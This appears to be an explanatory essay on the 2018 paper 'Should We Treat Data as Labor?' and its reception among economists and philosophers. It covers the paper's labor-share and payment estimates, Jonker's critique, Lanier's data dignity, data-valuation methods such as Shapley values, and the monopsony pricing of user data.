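# "Should We Treat Data as Labor?" (2018): the argument by Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and coauthors, and how economists answered it

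## The 2018 paper, its authors and the book Radical Markets

*Should We Treat Data as Labor? Moving beyond "Free"* is a five-page economics paper about who should profit from the data that people produce when they use the internet. Companies such as Google and Facebook collect that data, own it and keep the returns, which the paper's five authors call "data as capital". They propose an alternative, "data as labor", in which companies would recognize users as producers and pay them. The paper came out in May 2018 in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, where the American Economic Association prints short papers from its annual meeting. In the abstract, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) propose treating data "at least partially" as labor, a more guarded claim than the slogan suggests.

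Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and Diego Jiménez-Hernández worked at Stanford, Leonard Goff at Columbia, and Jaron Lanier and E. Glen Weyl at Microsoft. Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, belonged to the office of the chief technology officer. Weyl, an economist who also held a post at Yale, belonged to the research division. In the conference text of the paper, the group thanks Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, for their encouragement. The Microsoft connection matters because Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues single out Facebook and Google as the companies that rely most heavily on free data, and suggest that Microsoft "might even benefit" if users came to see themselves as producers. But they also list Microsoft among the companies that profit from cheap data.

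### Free services for free data

Lanier, Weyl and their coauthors object to the barter of free online services for users' data. The NPR reporter Stacey Vanek Smith once estimated what the services she used on a Saturday would otherwise have cost her. A YouTube video on unclogging a sink saved her a plumber's fee of at least $100, Yelp replaced a $10 restaurant guide, Google Maps replaced a $3 map, and Instagram replaced a roll of film and prints for friends. The total came to about $130. She paid no money for the services but provided data in return, which Weyl considers work.

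The data is valuable beyond advertising because companies now use it to build artificial intelligence. Engineers wrote the rules of early AI systems by hand, and those systems mostly disappointed. Current systems rely on machine learning, which starts from a large stock of examples in which people have already done the task, such as photographs with captions or sentences with their translations. The program produces an answer, and a training procedure measures how far it is from the human answer and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to shrink the gap. After enough rounds, the program can also handle pictures and sentences from outside the examples. A user who tags a friend in a photo or corrects a clumsy translation supplies another example.

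### From *Who Owns the Future?* to *Radical Markets*

Lanier had made the case five years earlier in his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), which proposed a micropayment to users every time their data earned a company money. Slashdot's *If Data Is the New Oil, Are Tech Companies Robbing Us Blind?* gives the example of a dating service whose matching software improves with every couple it pairs. If one customer's data helped to match two strangers, that customer would receive a small payment. Klimes's *A (Constructive) Critique of Data as Labor* traces the scheme to the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson, who wanted payments built into the links between documents. Lanier also coined the name "siren servers" for the dominant network services that get their data free or nearly so.

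Lanier objected that the barter of data for free services doesn't reward people according to what they contribute. Someone who uploads careful translations gets the same free search engine as someone who uploads nothing useful, so neither has a reason to supply better data, and neither learns what their data is worth.

Weyl came to the subject from the economics of missing markets. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues dated their draft December 27, 2017, posted it two days later on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, and presented it at the economists' annual meeting in January 2018. In the paper just before it in the same session, Weyl argued that creating or strengthening missing markets could relieve inequality, stagnation and political conflict at once. He called these "radical markets" and gave data as one that could work in the near term. The word "market" may mislead, since a radical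 market can take a good deal of intervention to set up. In *On Seriously Rethinking the Digital Economy*, a blog post on "Should We Treat Data as Labor?", Newport notes that a data market might need both user unions and government regulation.

The book followed in May 2018. In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl (2018) make five proposals, the last of which, in chapter 5, is to treat data as labor. The others are a property tax that requires owners to sell to anyone who offers the value they declared, a voting system that lets people spend more votes on the issues they care about most, visas that individuals can sponsor, and a ban on large investment funds owning competing companies. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, explains in the University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market* that "radical" means going to the roots, and that the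 reforms should begin as small experiments. Weyl has since criticized the book's "limitations and failings" in *Why I Am Not a Market Radical*, an essay for RadicalxChange, the movement that grew out of the book.

Chapter 5 of *Radical Markets* is longer than the five-page paper and includes a fuller plan for data unions and a comparison with other work that societies have left unpaid. In reading notes also titled *Radical Markets*, Appleton lists housework, the care of children and the elderly, and slavery among the parallels. The chapter is also the source of most of the numbers that newspapers later repeated.

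### The harms that the authors trace to free data

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues begin with the labor share, the part of a firm's or country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. They give its traditional average as 60 to 70 percent. Economists used to find its stability reassuring, since earlier waves of machinery had pushed people from job to job while the share stayed constant or even rose. More recent research had found it falling, and the technology companies seemed to the authors an early sign that it would fall further. Facebook, Google and Microsoft matched or exceeded Walmart in market value and value added, with between a tenth and a hundredth of its workers. In what they call their own "primitive attempts" at an estimate, the authors found that the labor share at such firms was a small fraction of the usual level.

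According to *Radical Markets*, labor receives 5 to 15 percent of income at the largest technology companies and 80 percent at Walmart. Eduardo Porter reported these figures in a March 2018 New York Times column, which VRROOM reposted as *The GAFA Should Pay For Every Data We Give Them*. Posner and Weyl warn that labor's national share could drop from about 70 percent to between 20 and 30 percent if the rest of the economy came to resemble the technology companies.

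The comparison shows less than it seems to. A software company can serve another million customers without hiring many people, so its labor share would be low even if it paid a modest price for all its data. A high labor share also doesn't mean good wages. The Institute for Policy Studies, in *America's 20 Largest Low-Wage Employers and the Affordability Crisis*, puts the median pay of a Walmart employee in 2024 at $29,469.

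Forecasts of automation lay behind the worry about income. The best known came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who found 47 percent of US jobs susceptible to automation within about twenty years, as Digital Trends reported in 2017. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues round this up to "as many as 50%" and draw the hopeful conclusion that if machines that learn from people do so much of the work, payment for the data they learn from could become a sizeable part of national income. Frey and Osborne, however, had estimated which jobs machines could in principle take over, without predicting that they would.

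The argument about productivity is more original. In 2018 AI had attracted much excitement but had done little for measured productivity, and the paper offers an explanation. People doing productive work expect a wage, and their employers do not give away internal records. The data that companies can gather free comes from people's leisure, such as clicks, posts and holiday pictures. AI developers therefore had plenty of data on how people shop but too little on how they work. When they needed skilled input, they found ways to avoid paying for it. They sent labeling tasks to strangers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, or got free answers from people learning a language on Duolingo or proving to a website that they were human. In neither case did they pay the person who knew most about the data. Posner qualifies this in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*,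 adding that the big companies do sometimes pay, as when they hire people to label photos, but largely out of public view.

This mechanism is plausible, but the authors call it only "a potential explanation". They cite evidence that productivity growth was slow and that AI had so far contributed little, but no evidence that free data was the cause.

The last harm concerns dignity. Young people were spending more time on social media and video games and becoming very good at them, but they and everyone else regarded this as consumption. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues link the lack of recognition to low self-esteem, online bullying and hate speech, and the wider disillusion of workers outside the high-tech cities to populist movements. Weyl told Marketplace, in *Should we be getting paid for providing data?* (2018), that young people who play games all day and feel shut out of society could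 win respect for what they contribute. The studies behind this passage measure how people spend their time, and do not show that unpaid posting makes anyone a bully or that a small payment would restore anyone's self-respect. The paper's own wording ("seem to have become involved") is suitably cautious.

### What payment might be worth

Posner and Weyl also estimate what ordinary people would gain. *Book Review*, a critical 2023 review from the blog Random Walks, quotes the passage. They suppose that within twenty years AI that does not pay its data suppliers will make up 10 percent of the economy, that labor's true share in that sector is two-thirds, as elsewhere, and that fair pay would raise the sector's output by 30 percent. The rest is multiplication:

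- A sector worth 10 percent of the economy that grows by 30 percent adds 3 percent to the whole.
- Two-thirds of the enlarged sector, which now equals 13 percent of the old economy, is just under 9 percent. That is the amount that moves from owners of capital to labor.

Porter puts the result at $20,000 a year for the median household of four. US output per person was then about $60,000, or $240,000 for four people, and 9 percent of that is a little over $20,000. So the household figure seems to be based on dividing the money evenly across the population, though wages are usually distributed unevenly.

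Posner and Weyl say openly that the inputs are suppositions. They base the 30 percent on an analogy with the productivity gains that accompanied fairer labor practices in the early twentieth century. The two-thirds is harder to accept, because it assumes what the argument has to establish, that the people who supply data contribute as much to AI as workers do to the rest of the economy. That share would also have to pay the engineers. According to Vanek Smith, Weyl's estimate for the present day was far smaller, about $1,000 a year for most people. The Random Walks reviewer would happily pay people who help refine a model, but expects payment for data in general to come "nowhere near" the wage of a job that AI has taken over.

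### The premises in 2026

The national labor share has not collapsed. The economist Anton Korinek, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, still puts it at about two-thirds of output, though such a rounded figure might not show a change of a few points. There is some evidence of a small decline in Abis and Veldkamp's *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production* (2022), which used hiring and wage data from investment management to estimate how data technologies change the mix of inputs. It predicted that the labor share in knowledge work may fall by 5 percent. That would be a real loss for workers, but much smaller than a fall to 20 or 30 percent of income. The twenty years that Frey and Osborne gave have not yet passed.

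The diagnosis of AI's weakness has aged badly, because free data did not keep AI confined to advertising and entertainment. Developers built the large language models of the 2020s mostly on text and images whose creators they did not pay, and those models are useful for a great deal of productive work. The diagnosis still partly holds for material that the open web lacks, which AI companies have begun to buy. But *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a survey of such deals, found that most of them do not pay the original creators.

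Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth run from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A 2026 working paper by Wachter contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over a decade, with what investors appear to believe. Productivity would have to multiply by about 2.7 for current spending on AI to break even. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). These forecasts matter for the $20,000 because a small AI sector would leave little to share out. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conceded in 2018 that if AI proved unproductive, it would hardly matter whether anyone treated data as labor.

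There is little new evidence on dignity. Fortune also describes a survey of nearly 11,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. Respondents expected real productivity gains along with pain for workers in exposed jobs, and they worried increasingly about younger generations and entry-level work. The fear that the paper describes clearly persists, but the survey does not show whether wages for data would calm it.

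### Reception

The idea appeared in newspapers before the paper was published. Porter's column came out in March 2018. Posner and Weyl made their case in the Wall Street Journal in April, as Posner (2018) noted in *Data as labor, and the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*. Facebook was then in trouble because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data for political campaigns. The five authors also wrote a plain-language version, *Should we treat data as labor?*, for Brookings, a Washington think tank. In it, they admitted that five pages could not cover all the complications and called on researchers from other fields to join in.

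The Economist covered the subject that July, in an article that The Living Library excerpts as *What if people were paid for their data?*. It opens with Jennifer Lyn Morone, an American artist who registered herself as a company and offered her personal data for sale in a London gallery, from £100 for a portion to £7,000 for everything. Few people bought. The article is sympathetic to Weyl but lists demanding conditions for paying people for data: a legal framework, much better technology for tracking data flows, and a "class consciousness" among people who say they value their privacy and then trade it away for almost nothing. It adds that research on what particular data is worth to an AI service was "in its infancy", which is a problem for a proposal to pay people according to that worth.

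Economists have cited the paper widely. In the IDEAS database, the works citing *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* include work by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan on the economics of social data, several papers by Shota Ichihashi on companies that trade in data, and Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates's study of declining business dynamism, as well as articles on electricity markets and the digital afterlife. Judging by the titles, many of these economists seem to have used the paper to frame their own questions, and few seem to have tested its central claim that payment would bring more and better data. David Fehrenbach and Carolina Herrando come closest with a 2021 experiment, though it studies customers who exchange personal data for a product rather than for a wage.

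## What it means to treat data as capital or as labor

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues set out the choice between data as capital and data as labor in a table of five rows. In slightly fuller words than theirs, it reads:

| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies own the data they collect | Individuals own the data they produce |
| Incentives | Profits from data reward entrepreneurs | Payments for data reward ordinary users |
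| Future of work | A universal basic income supports people whom AI displaces | People earn money from data work |
| Source of self-esteem | Life outside work | "Digital dignity" from data work |
| Social contract | Users get free services for free data | Strong institutions create and protect a market for data labor |

The table's rows on ownership and incentives are connected. Treating data as capital means seeing it as exhaust that people give off as they consume, so the company that captures it has a fair claim to the profit, which encourages innovation. If data is instead labor, it belongs to the people who produce it, and paying them will encourage them to supply more and better data. The table leaves out the trade-off that money paid to users can't also reward founders, and the authors do not estimate how much the change would reduce innovation.

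The rows on work and self-esteem are closer to forecasts. People who think of data as capital expect AI to displace workers. They respond with a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, or by reserving for humans the tasks AI fails at, and they look for dignity in leisure or in human contact offline. People who think of data as labor see machine learning as another technology that makes workers more productive, and expect it to create "data jobs" that people can take pride in. But these views don't have to go together. A country could pay a basic income and also make companies pay for data, and a person could earn money from data without being proud of it.

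The social contract between users and platforms depends on power. Free services come with constant surveillance, and the few platforms that collect most of the data can hold down what they offer for it, an ability economists call monopsony power. The authors therefore want what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "countervailing power", meaning institutions large enough to stand up to the platforms. Their argument implies that calling data labor would achieve little without such institutions.

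### Why the label might matter

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use history to argue that whether data is capital or labor depends on how people treat it. Slaveholders, and to a lesser extent feudal lords, treated farm work as their own possession. Liberal and labor reformers won workers recognition and a claim to the value their work added, which changed who received the proceeds even though the work itself stayed the same.

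Slavery is a heavy comparison for an argument that covers search queries. Enslaved people worked under threat of violence and knew who was taking what they produced, whereas a Facebook user can stop using the site. Slavery ended through laws, and in the United States a war, not because people changed their minds about how to classify work. The history does support the narrower point that a society can change who has a claim to the product of an activity, but it gives no reason to think that clicking is such an activity.

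The argument behind the table has three premises: users help create the data, the data is a productive input, and how a society classifies an input affects who earns money from it and how much of it people supply.

The authors admit that users do not create the data alone, since companies have to track, record and organize what people do. The longest defense of the users' part comes from Julian David Jonker, who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School. In *Is Data Labor? Two Conceptions of Work and the User-Platform Relationship* (Business Ethics Quarterly, 2025), Jonker compares the platform to a factory. A factory's tools and layout shape everything a worker does there, but the worker is still working. The comparison also answers the objection that data is a thing while labor is an activity. Data comes out of a continuing interaction between user and platform, and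 the user's side of that interaction is an activity.

The idea of data as labor works less well when the user does nothing in particular. Jonker mentions sensors that measure temperature and humidity to save energy in a building but can also reveal who is in the room and what they are doing. Someone whose body heat warms the room helps to create this data, but only by being there.

The claim that data is productive is easier to accept. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026), in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, describe AI companies that have already scraped most of the text and images on the internet and are now turning to workplaces. A photograph from May 2026 shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, wearing cameras on their heads to record their movements. Companies would be unlikely to collect data this way if it were useless, but its value in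 bulk doesn't establish what one person's data is worth.

The claim about classification is the most open to criticism. Jonker starts from the textbook theory, in which the incomes of land, labor and capital depend on supply and demand, not on what the inputs are called. In that theory, the supply of land is also more or less fixed, whatever the price. Much user data is similar, because people would look up a restaurant whether or not anyone paid them for the query. Paying these users would transfer money to them without bringing in much more data. Payment could bring in more of the data that takes effort to produce, such as careful translations. So the argument about fair shares applies most widely to data that people produce anyway, while the argument about productivity applies mainly to data they wouldn't otherwise supply.

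### Why the choice is not all or nothing

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the choice between capital and labor "too simplistic and extreme". An AI system depends on data, but also on computers, programmers, entrepreneurs and what economists would call land, which here means the income a network earns because everybody is already on it. A company can to some extent substitute one of these for another. Working out the right share for each requires measurements that nobody had made in 2018, and the authors say only that they doubt the users' share would be negligible in a competitive market.

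Workers' skills, which economists call "human capital", already fall between labor and capital. A firm can't own them because workers carry their skills with them, but firms invest in training and try to protect that investment with clauses that stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Jonker concludes that an input can sit on a spectrum between labor and capital and need a mixture of rules, which could also be true of data.

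The only "third way" that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues see is the failure of AI, which would leave little to divide. If AI succeeded even partly, society would have to divide the proceeds, and leaving things alone would be a decision in favor of the companies. The claim that failure would leave little to divide seems slightly too strong. By the paper's own account, Google and Facebook built their businesses on advertising targeted with user data, and the data only later became valuable for AI more broadly. Users could have asked for a share of the advertising money even if AI had come to nothing.

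### What people ordinarily mean by work

In their Brookings article, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues write that "we now work all day, every day". Their examples are tagging an old friend in a birthday picture, asking Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. Most people would find it strange to call these activities work. Jonker tries to explain why with what he calls the folk conception of labor, the everyday idea that contrasts work with leisure and with idleness.

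He illustrates it with two gamers. Joti, an investment analyst, is relaxing with *Call of Duty* when her spouse calls her to dinner with the children. She says she is busy, and her spouse can fairly reply that she is only playing video games. Johan plays the same game professionally and is practicing the same maneuver when his spouse calls. His spouse can complain that he is working at dinnertime, but can't say that he isn't busy. Since the two are physically doing the same thing, the difference must lie in the priority that they and the people around them give it.

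Effort matters too, although Jonker requires little of it. It is enough for people to commit their body, their will or at least their schedule to the job, so a celebrity who gives up an evening of television for a paid appearance is working. People feel that work in this sense deserves pay and some acknowledgment. Most data contributions fall short of these standards because they take little effort and people wouldn't change their plans to make them.

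A game company could record the same moves from Joti and Johan and learn the same things from both. In hoping to win respect for young gamers, Weyl in effect wants people to see Joti a little more as they see Johan.

Jonker uses the everyday view to explain why the idea of data as labor sounds wrong to many people, including some who might have good reason to support it. He does not claim that the view is right. It grew out of European philosophy and industrial jobs, and the same habits of thought long kept people from counting housework and child care as work.

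### Four cases

In 2023, Li, Vincent and colleagues defined data labor more broadly, as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation" (quoted in Data Ethics Club, 2023). They also ask whether data labor is "legible", meaning whether the people who do it know that someone is capturing it. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they extend the idea to anything that people publish online, since web crawlers may collect it without their knowledge. This definition makes nearly everyone with an internet connection a data laborer, so it is not much help in deciding whom to pay, and particular cases are more useful.

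**A paid image labeler** is doing labor on any view. The labeler knows what the data is for, makes an effort and earns money. Jonker sets such work aside because society already treats it as labor. But the case casts some doubt on the hope that payment will bring recognition and dignity. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, describes the "invisible labor" of people on platforms that pay by the task, including Venezuelans who started during their country's economic collapse. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, makes a similar complaint in an interview with the AI Now Institute.

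Some websites use reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to identify images to prove that they are human, and the answers can serve as labels for machine learning. A visitor may produce the same labels as a paid labeler, but spends a few seconds, may not know that anyone will use the answers, and only wants to get into the website. It would be odd to call this a job. Still, a company that gets free from visitors what it would otherwise buy from labelers is a good example of what the 2018 paper objects to. In the company's defense, the test also keeps out automated programs, which benefits the website and its users.

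**A bilingual user correcting a machine translation** is the unpaid case most favorable to the paper's argument. The correction takes skill and deliberate effort, so payment might well bring in more corrections. It differs from a job mainly in that people don't give it the same priority. Some users may also prefer to do it as a favor, as Wikipedia volunteers do, and might not welcome being paid per correction.

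A professor typing a search query is working for the university. Jonker asks whether the professor is also working for the search engine, which learns from the query and the professor's clicks. He thinks most people would say no, because the query takes little skill and adds almost nothing to the finished algorithm. The question is harder for the factory workers with cameras on their heads. Their employer already pays them to make goods, but a recording of how they do it might help train a robot for the same job, and it isn't obvious that their ordinary wage covers that use.

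The philosopher Tae Wan Kim and the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent suggest a middle position in *Are We Horses?* (2026), calling scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs a "thin form of labor". The phrase fits these cases better than simply calling them labor or not labor, but it leaves open how thin labor can be before people are owed nothing for it.

### The weak bargaining position of users

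Jonker finds a better argument for data as labor by asking why the law regulates work rather than what work feels like. His answer, which he calls the political economy of labor, is that workers typically bargain from a weak position. Nearly everyone needs a steady income, and most people can get one only by selling their labor. A firm can usually manage without one worker more easily than the worker can manage without the job. And because an employment contract can't cover every situation, the employer keeps an open-ended authority that it may abuse. Minimum wages and the right to strike are responses to this imbalance.

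Users are in a similar position, according to Jonker. Nearly everyone who uses the internet hands over data. A platform is barely affected when one person leaves, so threatening to leave gives that person no bargaining power. Platforms also keep data for purposes they may not have thought of yet, which leaves users open to another Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Investors can't easily see what managers do with their money, so the law makes companies disclose information. Users can't see what happens to their data either, but Jonker thinks their ignorance is a symptom of weak bargaining power. With more power, they could insist that platforms tell them and ask permission. He points to the European Union's cookie notices, which gave people information but no power to negotiate. As a result, people got annoyed and went on accepting the surveillance.

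The analogy has at least two weaknesses. People who lose a job may be unable to pay the rent, while people who leave a social network lose a service, sometimes an important one. And a weak bargaining position is not unique to labor. A farmer who can sell milk to only one dairy has the same problem, and farmers have responded by forming cooperatives without anyone classifying milk as labor. Jonker partly anticipates this, since he presents the political-economy view only as a reason to regulate certain productive activities in the same way, not as a definition of labor. That conclusion is modest, but it addresses the question in the 2018 paper, which was only whether society should *treat* data as labor.

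Shoshana Zuboff, who made the phrase "surveillance capitalism" famous in a 2019 book, denies that users' data is labor, because nobody pays them for it. In her account, users are a source of raw material. Platforms collect data on their behavior and use it to improve services that hold their attention, which produces more data. The platforms use this data to make predictions that they sell to advertisers. Jonker accepts that Zuboff may be right about the definition, but replies that the users in her account still have the same role as workers in Marxist theory, as the source of a surplus that the owners keep. One could go further and argue that lack of pay is a poor test, because it would also exclude housework and the work of enslaved people.

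### Ownership, investment and basic income

Data as labor overlaps with personal ownership of data, the first row of the table. But an owner can sell data once, cheaply, and have no further say over it. Jonker expects that many users would do that, so he prefers protections that apply to a continuing relationship. Kim and Vincent likewise argue that the fairness of the platform's terms matters, not who owns the data.

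In another proposal, from 2021, Kim and three coauthors argued that users contribute data much as shareholders contribute money, and should receive a financial stake in return. Confusingly, they called this "data as capital", which is the 2018 paper's name for the arrangement in which companies keep everything. The practical difference from labor is that investors bear more risk, since an employee has a contractual right to wages whether or not the company makes a profit, while an investor may get nothing if the company fails. Kim's later work with Vincent puts more weight on labor. The title of that work refers to horses. Miller explains in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* that horses leave manure behind, and that Kim and Vincent think technology companies regard people's data in much the same way.

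A universal basic income, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone contributes. The state would pay someone who never goes online as much as someone who corrects translations all day, and the platforms' terms could stay as they are. Lanier still presents paid contribution as an alternative to it. Foresight Institute's May 2026 podcast *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative* introduces his proposal as a third option beside mass unemployment and a government handout, in which people earn money from new kinds of creative work that improve AI.

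### Data dignity and AI as the work of people

Lanier and Weyl later adopted the name "data dignity" for the idea that people whose data makes digital services work should get credit, pay and decent conditions. Lanier bases this idea on his view that people should see AI as a new way to collaborate with each other rather than as a new creature.

He explains this in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*. A program can learn from statistics to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, and a much larger one trained on the whole internet can recognize almost anything. The process can also run in reverse. The program starts from random static and keeps the changes that make it look more like a cat, until a cat appears. If someone asks for a cat that uses a parachute while playing a mandolin, the picture has to pass several of these tests at once,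 and the result can be one that nobody has drawn before. This account is simplified, but his point is that people made all the pictures from which the program learned what cats, parachutes and mandolins look like.

An illustrator may have a claim to payment for an AI-generated picture if it comes from a collaboration that includes the illustrator, but there is no particular reason to pay if it comes from a creature. "Big-model AI is made of people", Lanier wrote in the New Yorker in 2023, in a passage that NAB Amplify quotes. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes his proposal to identify those people by calculating provenance, which means estimating how much particular inputs influenced a result. He thinks this would also help with safety, because developers who know where a model's behavior comes from could turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources.

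Lanier was still making the case on the podcast *StarTalk* in May 2026. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that he compared a large language model to Wikipedia, but with far less voluntary contributions and far less visible contributors. He still works at Microsoft, under an agreement that he can criticize the company if he makes clear he isn't speaking for it (transcript by Pangambam, 2026, in *StarTalk*).

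Data dignity partly avoids the question of whether producing data counts as work in the everyday sense. Illustrators and translators plainly do skilled work, so the only dispute is whether an AI company owes them anything for using it. Data dignity does less for people who only scroll and click, because a calculation of influence would probably assign most of them very little.

Lanier says that the two ways of thinking about AI are equivalent "from a strict technical point of view". If so, choosing one can't by itself show that anyone deserves to be paid. Human painters also learn from other people's pictures and usually owe them nothing. A supporter of data dignity needs a further reason to treat a company that learns from millions of pictures at once differently, and the weak bargaining position of the people who made the pictures is probably a better reason than the nature of AI. Developers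 also now train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so some of the training material comes from the model's own attempts. People wrote many of the problems and most of the text the model learned from first, but their contribution to the result becomes harder to trace.

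## Why users are paid so little for their data

Users may get almost no money for their data because they bargain from a weak position, or because their data is worth little to platforms. Economists have also studied a third possibility, that a platform can learn most of what it wants to know about one person from other people's data. All three explanations can be partly true, but it matters which one dominates. Competition between platforms would help if platforms were holding the price down, but it would do little for people whose data adds almost nothing.

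Users do receive free services, but these don't grow with what a person contributes, so the price of any extra data is still zero.

### What one more person's data adds

A company in a competitive market would pay for data according to its marginal value, the extra revenue from having one more unit. For simple tasks, this value falls quickly as the company gets more data. If a shop estimates the average age of its customers by asking some of them, its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number it asks. Asking 10,000 customers instead of 100 cuts the error by 90 percent, but asking another 9,900 cuts the remaining error by less than a third.

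Suppose a company has a million users and their data is valuable only for reducing an error of this kind. One more user would then add about half a billionth of the data's total value. If the company paid every user at that rate, all million together would get 0.05 percent of the value, even if the company did not abuse its power.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues concede that the marginal value of data eventually "steeply declines" when it is used to estimate a fixed set of quantities. They argue that machine learning is different because more and better data lets it take on harder tasks, many of which can't even be started without a large number of examples. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a similar account of self-driving cars, in which a little data may be enough for emergency braking, while more may allow a car to drive on highways and in bumper-to-bumper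 traffic. If the harder tasks are disproportionately valuable, the marginal value of data could fall only slowly, or even rise.

Language models fit this argument fairly well. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. But those laws describe billions of words at a time, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* points out that they measure technical performance, which nobody has a good way to convert into prices.

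Rising returns would also make it impossible to pay everyone their marginal value. If doubling the data made it four times as valuable, paying everyone their marginal value would cost twice what all the data was worth, and the company would go bankrupt. Someone would have to accept less than their marginal value, and the usual theory of competitive wages doesn't explain who that would be.

Amazon's sales forecasts give some evidence against rising returns to data. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured whether the forecasts improved as the company gained data on more products and over more weeks. In theory, both should help, with diminishing returns. A longer sales history did improve the forecasts, but adding more products made essentially no difference. This shows that adding data on similar things can be useless, but it doesn't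 refute the 2018 paper, since forecasting sales is close to the kind of fixed problem for which that paper predicts declining returns. The study also didn't look at the number of customers.

Web search is closer to the services that Lanier and Weyl had in mind. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment to study why Google dominates search, and estimated that forcing companies to share search data would have only small effects. This could mean that user data isn't decisive for quality, but it could also be because many people stay with the search engine they already have and wouldn't notice if a rival improved.

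### Putting a price on a single example

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped to measure the value of data directly. The obvious way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), a paper on valuing training data, calls this the leave-one-out method. The method requires a new training run for every example, which is impractical for a large model.

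Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training example were removed, without retraining the model. The calculation combines how the example affected the model's internal numbers with how much a given prediction would change if those numbers changed slightly. A translation company could in principle estimate how much one user's correction had improved later translations and pay the user accordingly. Lanier, Weyl and their coauthors said in 2018 that they were pursuing this approach at Microsoft, though they expected "many conceptual and computational challenges".

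Duplication is one reason it is hard to value each user's data. Suppose two users submit the same correction, which is worth $1 to the company. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero, although the company would lose $1 if both were removed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. Whichever user comes first adds $1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50 cents and the payments total $1.

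An exact Shapley calculation needs an evaluation for every combination of contributors, so thirty contributors require more than a billion evaluations. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orderings of the contributors and uses stand-in models to reduce the amount of training. *Fast-DataShapley* trains a second model to predict the values. Both shortcuts look more practical for dividing money among a limited number of datasets than among a billion users. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists influence functions and Shapley values among the main ways to connect a model's output to its training data.

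Better measurement wouldn't necessarily raise users' pay. A company has no commercial reason to pay 50 cents to someone whose contribution it could do without. The Shapley value is a proposal for sharing the proceeds fairly, while the leave-one-out value is closer to what a buyer would offer.

### What the training text would cost and what companies pay

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On these assumptions, a 2,000-word blog post costs $4 and a novel $150. These figures are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, whereas its fifteenth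 edition cost $32 million before printing.

Even so, they found that the text would typically have cost ten to a thousand times as much as training the models. For three of the ten organizations whose finances they checked, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

This estimate measures cost, which can be very different from marginal value. People wrote most of the text for other reasons and have already done the work. An AI company that had to pay $4 for one particular blog post could leave it out and end up with practically the same model. So the estimate is better evidence of how much work the companies got for free than of what any one writer could have charged.

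Actual prices vary widely. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data*, HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 a title, over thirty times Kandpal and Raffel's figure for a novel, and split the money evenly with the authors. Independent music brings €0.30 to €2 a track. AI companies also pay experts by the hour to produce specialized material that they can't find elsewhere. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to what Reddit's users have written, and the users get none of it. Shared among 100 million people, it would come to 60 cents each a year.

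Only 7 of the 24 major deals in that survey paid the original creators. Hamidah Oderinwale and Anna Kazlauskas, who wrote it, say the main reason is that one person's material is too small for an AI company to negotiate over. Free public collections of text and images also limit what sellers can charge. Buyers can't judge the quality of data without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they can copy it. This makes small direct sales awkward even when both sides would benefit.

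Low value alone can't easily explain why users get so little from the Reddit deal. Google evidently finds their combined data worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but Reddit controls access to it and would lose little if any one user left.

### Buyers who can hold the price down

A buyer has monopsony power if it can cut what it pays without losing all its suppliers. The usual measure is the supply elasticity, *e*, the percentage change in the amount supplied to that buyer when its pay rises by one percent. To attract one more unit, the buyer has to raise pay for all the units it already gets, so the true cost of the extra unit is pay × (1 + 1/*e*). The buyer makes the most profit where this cost equals marginal value, which gives:

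**pay = marginal value × *e* / (1 + *e*)**

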